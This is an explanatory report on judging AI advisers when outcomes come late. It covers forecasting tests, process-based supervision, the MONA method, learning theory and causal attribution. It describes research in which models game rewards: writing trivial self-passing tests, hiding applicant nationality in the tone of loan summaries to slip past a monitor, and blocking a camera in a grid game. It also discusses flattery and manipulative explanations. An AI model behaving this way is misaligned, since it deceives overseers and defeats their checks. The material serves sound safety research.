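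ForecastBench, another test, takes questions from prediction markets and from databases such as those of economic statistics. Epoch AI notes that models cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet. The best models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with an interest in the answer, objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the Metaculus result, where people and AI systems competed in the same season.

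Good scores on these questions do not yet show that an AI system can judge advice. To reward a recommendation, the developer needs conditional forecasts of what profit will be if the company drops the product and if it keeps it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the open questions about AI forecasters. They are harder to check because the company will do only one of the two. They can also be accurate but misleading. Companies that drop products are often in trouble already, so a forecaster may correctly expect low profits after a product is dropped even when dropping it is the right decision.

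Tournaments that publish results every season mostly test forecasts over weeks or months, and there is much less evidence about forecasts over years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant subjects were about equally accurate overall. It took three years to learn this, and the result provides little evidence about today's AI systems or about forecasts ten years ahead.

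A direct test of five-year forecasts takes five years, by which time the developer will have retired the model that made them. It also needs many questions. Suppose one forecaster's average squared error is 0.02 lower than another's, and the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The test would need almost 800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if many of the questions depend on the same recession or election.

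A developer could get an answer sooner by asking a model whose training data end in 2021 to forecast events in 2026. But this tests an old model, and the developer has to keep every later document away from it. The test also cannot show whether a newer model will still forecast well after future changes in the world.

### Scoring forecasters before anyone knows the answer

Some methods avoid the wait by scoring forecasters against each other. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser asks two separate groups of skilled forecasters the same question and scores each person by how close they come to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work carefully and honestly does best by working out the most likely truth, since the others should reach the same answer. The organiser can pay everyone the next day, even for a question about 2040.

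A self-resolving market asks forecasters for their estimates one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts and may add new information. After every forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as the answer and pays earlier forecasters according to how much closer they brought the estimate to it. The last few receive a flat fee because nobody comes after them to score them against. The reasoning is that the last forecaster has seen everything the others revealed, so their estimate is the best available substitute for the truth.

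Both methods reward agreement, which is good evidence of the truth only if forecasters do not share a mistake. Suppose the real chance that dropping a product will ruin a company is 60%, but almost everyone believes it is 20%. One forecaster has found the evidence for 60%. If the score is the squared difference from the other group's median, this forecaster is penalised 0.16 for reporting 60% and nothing for repeating the consensus. If the organiser waited and scored forecasts against the real outcome, reporting 60% would instead reduce the forecaster's expected squared error by the same amount, from 0.40 to 0.24.

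AI forecasters are especially likely to share mistakes, since even different models learn from much of the same text. If both groups also read a briefing that the AI adviser wrote, a misleading claim in it could shift both medians in the same direction. Using different models and separate sources, and withholding the adviser's briefing, would make shared errors less likely but could not rule them out.

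The organiser could also choose some questions at random, without telling the forecasters which ones, and wait for their real outcomes. If the organiser did this for 10% of questions, the best answer for the forecaster who knows the truth would be 24%, barely above the consensus. Making those questions count nine times as much would raise it to 40%, still well below 60%.

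## How process-based evaluation works

Leading indicators, forecasts and simulations are all ways to estimate early how a decision will turn out. An evaluator can instead ask whether the reasoning behind the decision is sound. If an AI adviser recommends dropping a product line, the evaluator can check whether it used the right sales figures and whether it considered that some customers buy the line together with other products. The evaluator can make both checks without waiting for next year's accounts.

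Training on judgements of this kind is process-based supervision, while training on observed results is outcome-based supervision. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) argues for judging the process. Ought is a research organisation that was then building an AI research assistant.

### Splitting a long decision into short tasks

Ought argues first that outcome data are very difficult or impossible to collect for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. People already trust some work without seeing results from anything like it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought also argues that a system trained on a measure of results will eventually learn to manipulate the measure.

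One of Ought's examples is an AI system that advises on trades, product launches and hiring. A developer could train it in three ways:

| Training | What the adviser learns to recommend |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Decisions like those that later made money |
| Process-based | Decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for a thorough evaluation |
| Mixed | Decisions that look good in advance, with a prediction of long-term results to choose between those that look about equally good |

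The mixed version uses forecasts only to choose between options that a person has already found reasonable, which limits the harm a bad forecast can do.

Ought proposes making long decisions easier to judge by splitting them into short tasks that each make sense on their own, an approach known as factored cognition. For example, someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements could first clarify the question, then search for studies. They would check whether each study addresses the question, whether it is a randomised trial and how likely it is to be biased. They would discard those that fail these checks and summarise the rest. A developer can collect human examples and ratings for each task without waiting to see whether anyone's health improves.

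The adviser could divide the product decision in the same way, by estimating the product's profit, the costs that would remain without it, and the sales of other products that would be lost without it. Even if all three estimates were right, the recommendation could still be wrong because nobody asked what competitors would do. Ought treats splitting a problem into steps as another task to supervise, but an evaluator will usually find it easier to spot an error in a listed step than to notice a missing one.

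### Early tests in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on school mathematics. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions step by step got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These two figures are rough, because the people checking the steps often disagreed.

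Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 95% each therefore scores about 60%. When this reward model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

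These results are weak evidence about slow decisions, because a computer could check every final answer immediately. The people judging the steps also had help that an evaluator of business advice would lack. Uesato and colleagues gave them a correct solution to compare with, and Lightman and colleagues gave them the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues also had people label mainly wrong solutions that the reward model had rated highly. In a smaller experiment, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. A developer can't choose business recommendations this way until the results show which ones were wrong.

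### Why scoring each step is not enough

Even if an evaluator scores every step, ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a system to use one step to raise its score on the next. Suppose an adviser first proposes how to measure the success of a new strategy, then recommends the strategy. The evaluator gives a demanding measure 0.6 and an easy one 0.4. But the easy measure makes almost any strategy look successful, so the recommendation earns 1.0 instead of 0.5. The total is 1.4 with the easy measure and 1.1 with the demanding one, so training favours the easy measure even though the evaluator scored it lower.

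Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action a[i] in situation s[i] that maximises the reward now plus the expected reward later:

r(s[i], a[i]) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s[j], a[j])]

The sum runs over every later step j up to the last one, T. E means the expected value, and γ (gamma) is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an evaluator's approval, A:

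r(s[i], a[i]) + A(s[i], a[i])

Approval is the evaluator's advance estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If the evaluator adds 0.3 for the demanding measure and nothing for the easy one, the measures score 0.9 and 0.4, so training favours the demanding one. The score for the second step trains only that step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the evaluator.

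Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control under each kind of training. They draw a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects later states of the world, and the rewards from those states count towards it. The agent therefore has an incentive to control those states and rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but their rewards don't count towards it, so the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. A business adviser trained this way would gain nothing by making next year's accounts look good, even if it knew how.

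The theorem covers the incentives that training creates, but those incentives do not fully determine what a model does. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA offers no guarantee. An agent could stumble on the first half of a harmful plan because that step looks good by itself, or it could have picked up long-term goals that its training did not reward. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for harmful plans.

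### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on a simple grid game. In the language tasks, both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced the first step.

A model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

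After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, along with a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the tests the model wrote, but MONA did better on separate tests that the model had not written. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

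The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. In the invented data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

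MONA reached roughly that score. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, although a monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as very low, but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

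In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect its earlier safety training had made it less likely to mention nationality openly. Removing the penalty would therefore not have been enough to prevent the hidden signals.

In the grid game, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then scoring with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from data that the MONA team released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always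 cheated, and the training stopped the cheating.

This is good evidence that MONA can prevent cheating that depends on linking several steps. But the researchers designed the tasks to make such cheating easy, and the language tasks had only two steps. In another experiment, even bidding agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion the researchers expected, so the experiment could not show whether MONA helps. None of the tasks had a delay, so the researchers could measure the true result immediately.

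### Why approval must not depend on what happened

For MONA to work, the approval for an action must not depend on the action's observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when it does in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The model in training again learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the copy's decisions responded to it.

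They describe six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The evaluator imagines finishing the task without the AI, and approves the action if it would help.
2. The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on.
3. The evaluator relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The evaluator finishes the task in a realistic simulator, or in the real world, and uses the result.
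5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The AI finishes the task in the real world, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. Other researchers propose forecasts and simulations as substitutes for slow outcomes, and most of these belong further down the list.

A more accurate forecast can make MONA less safe. MONA's protection comes from people understanding why a step should help, and an accurate forecast doesn't give them that understanding. Suppose a prediction market estimates how well each loan summary will score. Traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. The evaluator would then approve the summary and reward the cheating without understanding it.

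### Whether late outcomes can improve the evaluator

Ignoring results altogether would discard useful evidence. If dozens of companies followed similar advice and most lost money, an evaluator should presumably become more sceptical of that advice. But if every late result affects the evaluator's approval, MONA could become delayed training on outcomes.

*MONA*, a blog post about the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, allows the evaluator to spend thousands of hours researching an action's likely consequences. This research would naturally include how earlier decisions turned out, so the rule does not seem to require an evaluator who knows no history. The post does forbid scoring individual steps by working backwards from outcomes. The MONA experiments did not test an intermediate case, in which the evaluator studies the delayed results of the AI's own earlier advice and then judges its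 new advice before seeing how it turns out.

What the evaluator learns from the results probably matters more than whether it sees them. A manager who finds that customers left because they used to buy two products together can check whether the same reason applies to the next proposal. A model trained to predict profit from old recommendations may learn to approve whatever came before high reported profits. If some of those profits came from hiding costs, the model will approve of hiding costs, and MONA will train the adviser to hide them.

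In the discussion below the blog post, one participant suggested having a weaker, trusted model judge a stronger model's ideas and learn over time which ones worked. Someone replied that if the weaker model were trained to succeed at the task, it would learn to accept all of the stronger model's advice and would no longer hold it back.

Heath tried replacing perfect approval in the box game with approval learned from recorded games. One statistical model estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it would lead to cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can hardly play has little chance to cheat.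 Heath's method also needs examples that someone has already identified as cheating, and finding those is a large part of the problem for slow business decisions.

Decisions that people made before the company adopted the AI adviser might be a safer source of lessons, because the adviser could not have influenced their results. But the evaluator would learn less from them about any strategy that only the AI has proposed.

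### Persuasive steps and shared mistakes

MONA still leaves the agent with an incentive to win approval for the step it is taking now. It does not remove the incentive to flatter the user, for example, since a single answer can do that. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote a program that only listed the expected answer to each test. This cheating takes one step, so MONA did not remove the incentive for it. It brought no net gain in reward only because the researchers also penalised long programs.

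Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, expects a system trained this way to make its proposals look better than they are. Its explanations could gradually become manipulative and include false claims wherever the evaluator can't check. He still accepts that this is much less dangerous than rewarding a system for gaining power in the real world.

Checking a step can also require knowing most of the project. Byrnes imagines an AI system designing an aeroplane that proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent question, but the evaluator would need to understand much of the design to tell it from many similar questions that are useless. An evaluator also can't easily tell whether a system that asks to buy a document already has the information in it. Both problems could make the system less useful as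 well as harder to supervise.

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an evaluator can judge accurately. This limits how much an agent can do in one step without anyone understanding it, but it does not shorten the wait for the consequences. An agent may reach a recommendation to drop a product line through 20 short steps of reasoning, and the effect on customers will still take a year to appear.

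Smaller steps would not help with the factory system either, since postponing a repair is already a single action. If the evaluator correctly expects later breakdowns to cost $3,000 and subtracts that from the $1,000 saved, the action scores −$2,000 and MONA discourages it. If the evaluator expects only $500 of damage, the action scores $500 and MONA encourages it. Training on the factory's actual costs would eventually correct that mistake, so keeping outcomes out of training does harm when the records are accurate and the evaluator is wrong.

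Evaluators are especially likely to miss an error they share with the AI. In the test-writing task, the same kind of model wrote the tests and scored them. Adding evaluators does not help if they all share the mistake, as with forecasters who are scored against each other. If the evaluators and the adviser all wrongly believe that customers rarely care about a discontinued product, every evaluator will approve a step based on that belief. Customers leaving next year could reveal the error, but under MONA the adviser will keep making it until someone changes the evaluators' minds.

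## Whether process-based evaluation can compete with training on outcomes

A rival developer that trained on last year's results might correct such a mistake and win over the company's clients. Many developers might refuse to judge only the process if it meant losing clients this way.

Suppose two developers start with the same adviser, the same computing power and equally good evaluators. One trains the adviser only on the evaluators' judgements of its reasoning, while the other also trains it on results as they arrive. The question is whose clients do better, and how long it takes for a difference to appear.

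If results take 270 days and neither developer has old records to learn from, the two advisers are equally good for the first 270 days. After that, the gap depends on how many results arrive each day. Exposing the $500 flaw took roughly 25,000 results with the advice and as many without it. At 2,000 recommendations a day, the second developer has enough results from its own clients by about day 283. Each day the first developer lags behind after that costs its clients $1 million. At 20 recommendations a day, the second developer has to wait until day 1,520, more than four years after it started.

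An adviser that gives better advice may still lose customers to a worse one. In MONA's coding experiment, a buyer who saw only the models' scores on tests the models had written would have picked the worse model. Buyers of advice that takes years to judge are in much the same position, because they have to choose an adviser before they know whose advice was good.

### Why results might win

Process-based evaluation may struggle to compete because, as Christiano pointed out, developers learn more from running code than from reading it. He did not know how large this advantage was, but he feared that it would often push developers towards training on outcomes. In his example, though, the results arrive within an hour.

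The history of machine learning also favours training on outcomes. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) acknowledges that researchers in computer vision and language processing began with systems made of parts with separate jobs, then replaced them with networks trained end to end on the final result. The earlier systems performed much worse, and nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. Ought expected strong pressure to make the same change elsewhere, because end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure. It also thought that leading laboratories preferred training on outcomes partly out of habit, even in some cases where it worked less well.

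The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar experience in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that learned to reason largely from whether its final answers were right. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step, without success. It found steps hard to define outside mathematics, automatic labels unreliable and human labels too costly to collect at scale. It also expected a model in training to exploit any learned scorer. But R1's developers could instead train on mathematical answers that they could check at once, an option the business adviser's developer lacks.

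Process-based evaluation also can't reward a good idea that the evaluator doesn't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human would have approved it in advance. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems and would try better monitoring first.

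Unlike a business adviser, AlphaGo had an exact definition of winning and could play huge numbers of games against itself. An adviser that sees a few hundred results a year is unlikely to discover a strategy comparable to that move by training on them, so a developer that ignores those results gives up less than the Go example suggests.

Developers can also choose a middle course between process-based evaluation and training on outcomes. In the box-pushing game, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval to make it less accurate. The agent then had to count rewards from more of its later steps to play well, but counting too many led it to cheat. Even with a lot of noise, they found a middle range in which it played well without cheating. A developer training an AI for business might similarly count next month's results but not next year's.

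### How much training a slow result allows

Cursor's five-hour loop could run about 17,500 times in ten years, compared with five times for a loop that waits two years for the results of each new model. Ought argues that this difference will make AI better at persuading people in short conversations than at making policy or predicting the long-term effects of vaccines, unless developers learn to supervise the process.

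Old records help somewhat with the problem of slow feedback. Christiano thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. Those records would show how people's plans turned out, but would be less informative about strategies that only an AI system has proposed.

A model trained on results can also learn the wrong thing from them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Qwen3-30B proposed ways to improve the training of small language models, and an automated system ran the experiments. Reinforcement learning on the results improved the average proposal but not the best ones, because the model learned to prefer safe ideas that were easy to carry out. On one task, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end.

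Showing a model earlier ideas with their results and asking for improvements worked much better than changing its weights. On the task of training a small model to solve math problems, this raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course on the same problem. The best idea came in the third round of 50 experiments. If each experiment took a year and a company could run 50 at once, three rounds would take three years. Outcomes can therefore be useful even when there is time for only a few rounds, provided that many trials can run at once and the problem stays the same.

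### Two theoretical results that seem to conflict

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare learning from two kinds of record. Each record describes a chain of H steps. With process supervision it includes the true reward for every step, and with outcome supervision it includes only the total. A learner that has only totals can look for the step rewards that fit them best. Jia and colleagues prove that its error in estimating the value of a new strategy is then at most of order

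H^(3/2) × √(C ln(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of records, N is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new strategy makes any step more common than it was in the records.

If C stays the same, a chain twice as long needs eight times as many records for the same accuracy. That increase is moderate, and Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is not inherently much harder than process supervision. C stays smaller because it compares single steps rather than whole chains. For example, if a strategy makes ten independent choices and picks a certain option twice as often as before in each, C is 2, even though the full combination of ten has become 1,024 times as common.

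Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about a narrower task, which is to find out from final results whether one early step was good. He assumes that every later stage blurs the difference between a good step and a bad one, so that at most a fraction η of the statistical evidence survives each stage. With n results, the learner can judge a step only if the number of stages after it is no more than about

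ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

where Δ² measures how different the good and bad steps looked at first. If Δ² is 0.1 and η is 0.9, a million results reach back about 110 stages. With η at 0.7 they reach back only 32. A thousand results, a more plausible number for slow decisions, reach back 44 and 13 stages. To judge a step beyond that limit, the number of results must grow exponentially with the distance.

Both theorems can be true because they make different assumptions about coverage. Emadi explains that in his setting C grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so Jia and colleagues' bound still holds but is very weak. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own data and prove a similar guarantee when coverage is good. But they also construct a problem in which, even with only two steps, learning from totals takes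 exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards as the number of features that determine the reward grows.

Coverage is poor when an AI proposes a new strategy. If no company in the records ever tried a certain kind of contract, C has no upper limit for an adviser that recommends it, and the reassuring theorem does not apply.

In Emadi's first example, a bad step 110 stages before the end changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. The mistake is undetectable from results because it hardly affects them. Emadi's limit is therefore a small concern for a single decision, but it matters when a system repeats the mistake many thousands of times or when the recorded outcome leaves out some of the harm.

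Neither theorem shows that human evaluators would do better, because both assume that process supervision has the true value of each step, which nobody can supply for a decision to drop a product line. Even perfect labels can mislead a developer who adds them up. Emadi points out that a chain of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, scores 99 out of 100 on average but has only a 37% chance of being error-free.

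### What outcomes reveal about single steps

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn about judging steps from final results. Their model reads a solution it didn't write, reasons through it, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the solution succeeded. Training rewards only the final prediction. If checking the steps helps the model predict the result, training should also make it better at checking steps.

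The table shows how well two versions of a small model found errors before and after this training. For mathematics, the score combines finding the first error with recognising solutions that have none. For agent tasks, such as searching the web or serving customers, the score is how accurately the model located the first error.

| Model | Mathematics | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
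| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7 → 49.1 |

The two scores are not directly comparable, but the difference in improvement is large. Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to a looser link between steps and results in agent tasks. A wrong step usually makes a mathematical answer wrong, but an agent can fail without any clearly wrong step because it gathered too little evidence or never took a necessary action.

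They also prove a lower bound on how much the model's thinking must reveal about the steps. The bound is the initial uncertainty about the result, minus a term for the model's prediction errors, minus the uncertainty that would remain if someone knew which steps were right. Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first, which is one bit of uncertainty. In mathematics, the steps may fully determine the result, and a model that predicts it with 95% accuracy must then have at least 0.71 bits of information about them. For business advice, suppose sound reasoning succeeds 60% of the time and unsound reasoning 40%. Knowing whether the reasoning is sound still leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is negative and gives no guarantee.

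This weakens the case for training on outcomes in slow domains, where luck and other people's decisions affect most results. It also weakens the hope that a developer could use late results to train a good process evaluator cheaply. In one experiment, a model kept getting better at predicting results while its judgements of the steps got worse.

### Research plans graded on paper

Research planning is one of the few slow activities on which anyone has tried process-based training at scale. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract a research goal from each of thousands of published papers, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. They trained Qwen3-30B to write plans of up to 750 words. The model in training could not see the rubrics. An unchanging copy of it used them to grade the plans, and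 nobody ran the planned experiments.

For 100 goals, twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the plans a model wrote before and after training, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time.

| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
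| Which is more sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The training clearly produced plans that experts like better, but it is uncertain whether it produced better research, and the drop in feasibility is a bad sign. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out AI-written ideas, the ideas lost their early lead over human-written ones, and some had included human evaluations that nobody had time to run. The experts who predicted better results from the new plans were making the same kind of judgement that failed in that study.

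The grader also became less reliable as training continued. After about 120 training steps, the model's own grades kept rising, but those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising with them. The model's grader rated the plans as increasingly cost-effective, while Claude rated them as less so. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. A developer working with the strongest model available would have no stronger grader to check against.

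The training also used outcomes indirectly, because the rubrics came from finished studies and so contained some knowledge of which choices had worked. This is a sensible way to use late outcomes, since the model learns general requirements from other people's results and gains nothing by making its own results look good. But it requires many completed projects, which are available in science but not to a company entering a new market.

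### Training on fast tasks and hoping the skill carries over

A developer could avoid the choice by training a system on tasks with quick results and relying on it to apply what it learned to slow ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and Christiano debated this online when GPT-3 was still their example of a large language model. Ngo expected developers to do this by teaching good reasoning on fast tasks. He thought trial and error over a year was too slow to shape a system much, and that people achieve most things through deliberate design and experiments lasting days or weeks.

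Christiano asked whether a system that predicts accurately over 1, 10 and 100 minutes should also do so over 1,000 minutes, and considered such questions wide open. He noted that going from one second to one month multiplies the time by more than a million, while going from one month to two years multiplies it by only 24. Ngo replied that a longer task is often a different task. For example, making someone more knowledgeable in ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing original research. Ngo allowed that prediction could be an exception.

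They also disagreed about whether a system's aims would carry over to longer projects along with its skills. Christiano worried that a system trained on ratings people give after a week would learn to do whatever people rate highly, and would pursue high ratings just as competently in projects lasting a year. Ngo thought it would more naturally learn to follow instructions, because it sees the instructions but not the ratings. The later finding that o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training counts against Ngo's expectation, at least for that model.

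Recent results on transfer are mixed. Goel and colleagues found that a model trained only on medical research goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, according to AI graders. But the small model that Mule and colleagues trained to compare research ideas did much worse in other fields. In the simulated wholesale business, training on single days lowered profit over the quarter, while training on the last few weeks made the model more consistent over full quarters. None of these studies tested transfer from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting years.

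Training on the outcomes of fast tasks can also damage the written reasoning that a process evaluator relies on. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, warn that rewarding only final answers can make those answers more accurate while making the written reasoning less accurate, complete or consistent. The developer can ignore this on a fast task and check the answer, but the evaluator of a slow task has little except the reasoning to go on.

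### An experiment that would decide it

Nobody has directly compared training on process-based evaluation with training on outcomes under a long delay. Researchers could do so without waiting years by using a task with quick results and withholding those results from training for a set time. The automated system for running AI experiments would suit this well. In one of its tasks, each experiment takes 25 minutes on eight chips, and 128 can run at once. Sixty rounds would take about 25 hours. If researchers withheld each result for ten rounds, the run would span six delays.

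They could train four copies of the same model:

- One learns only from evaluators who read its proposals and never see results.
- One learns from the same evaluators and from results that are ten rounds old.
- One learns only from evaluators, but the evaluators may study results that are ten rounds old before they judge new proposals.
- One trains beforehand on experiments lasting a few minutes, then receives no further training.

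Each copy's experiments would use about 25,600 chip-hours. After every round, the researchers would test each copy's proposals in separate, larger experiments that never enter the training, and record the average and best results. They should repeat the comparison with five results per round instead of 128, since slow decisions rarely produce many results. They should also change the task partway through, so that old results become misleading.

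The test also needs to give the copies a way to cheat. When the researchers were first building the system, models several times altered a network so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict, which made its score meaningless. The researchers fixed this, but a comparison could leave a similar loophole open to see which copies learn to use it.

If the copy trained on outcomes took four times the feedback delay to pull ahead, a developer facing a two-year delay could train on process evaluations alone for about eight years before falling behind. If the outcome-trained copy pulled ahead soon after the first results arrived, including in the separate experiments, that developer would have little time. If that copy led only on the score it was trained to raise, it might attract more customers while giving them worse advice.

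## Attributing late outcomes to AI advice

Training on late outcomes improves an adviser only if the developer attributes each outcome to the right cause. Suppose a company follows its AI adviser's recommendation to drop a product line, and profit falls from $2 million to $1.8 million the next year. The developer could score the advice as a $200,000 mistake. But if a recession would have cut profit to $1.7 million had the company kept the product line, the advice saved the company $100,000, and training on that score would discourage the adviser from giving similar advice when it would help.

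### What would have happened without the advice

The effect of advice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Write Y(1) for the company's profit with the advice and Y(0) for its profit without it. The effect is

Y(1) − Y(0)

The company either gets the advice or does not, so one of these numbers is always missing, however long anyone waits. Statisticians call the missing number the counterfactual outcome. Nobody can rerun a real year to find it, the way Bansal and colleagues could rerun a simulated morning with one order changed.

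An average effect is easier to estimate. If a developer randomly chooses which of many companies get the advice, the two groups would have earned about the same on average without it, so the difference between their average profits is a fair estimate of the average effect.

### How comparisons go wrong

Most companies choose for themselves whether to ask for advice. Suppose 1,000 companies ask about a product line and earn an average of $1.8 million the next year, while 1,000 companies that never asked earn $2 million. Companies often ask because they are in trouble, so the first group might have earned only $1.7 million without the advice. The comparison then mixes two things:

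observed difference = effect of the advice + difference that existed anyway

−$200,000 = $100,000 + (−$300,000)

Trouble at a company is a confounder because it makes the company more likely to ask the AI for advice and also lowers its profit. The developer can compare companies of the same size with similar past sales, but it cannot adjust for a worry that a manager never wrote down.

Some companies will ignore the advice. If 40% of those that asked drop the product and gain $250,000 each, the average gain across all that asked is $100,000. Comparing companies that followed the advice with those that ignored it reintroduces confounding, because a manager who ignores advice may know something the adviser does not. In a randomised trial, comparing all the companies offered the advice with all those not offered it avoids this problem. Dividing the difference in average outcomes between these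 two groups by the share that followed the advice gives the effect of following it, but only if the offer changed nothing for the companies that ignored it.

While the developer waits for an outcome, other events also affect it. If a client's profit rises by 5% over nine months while the rest of its industry's rises by 8%, a before-and-after comparison would treat the 5% as a benefit of the AI's advice, even though the advice may have reduced the client's growth.

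Advice to one company can also affect its competitors. If a company that uses an AI adviser takes $100,000 of profit from a competitor that doesn't, comparing the two shows a gain of $200,000, although the industry as a whole has gained nothing. If the competitor instead copies what the advised company did, the comparison may show no gain.

The company will see next year's sales of the products it kept, but not what the dropped ones would have sold. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes enter the data. An adviser that wrongly recommends dropping seasonal products will never get data showing that one recovered, so retraining on the company's results cannot correct the error. Managers sometimes overrule the adviser and keep a product, but they choose products they believe in, so the results make the adviser's other rejections look more mistaken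 than they were.

A company can directly estimate how often an AI adviser wrongly rejects products by keeping a few of the rejected products at random. If the adviser recommends dropping 200 products, the company keeps 20 of them, and 12 make money, then roughly 60% of the rejections were probably mistakes, give or take about 20 percentage points. To get this estimate, the company has to carry products that it expects to lose money.

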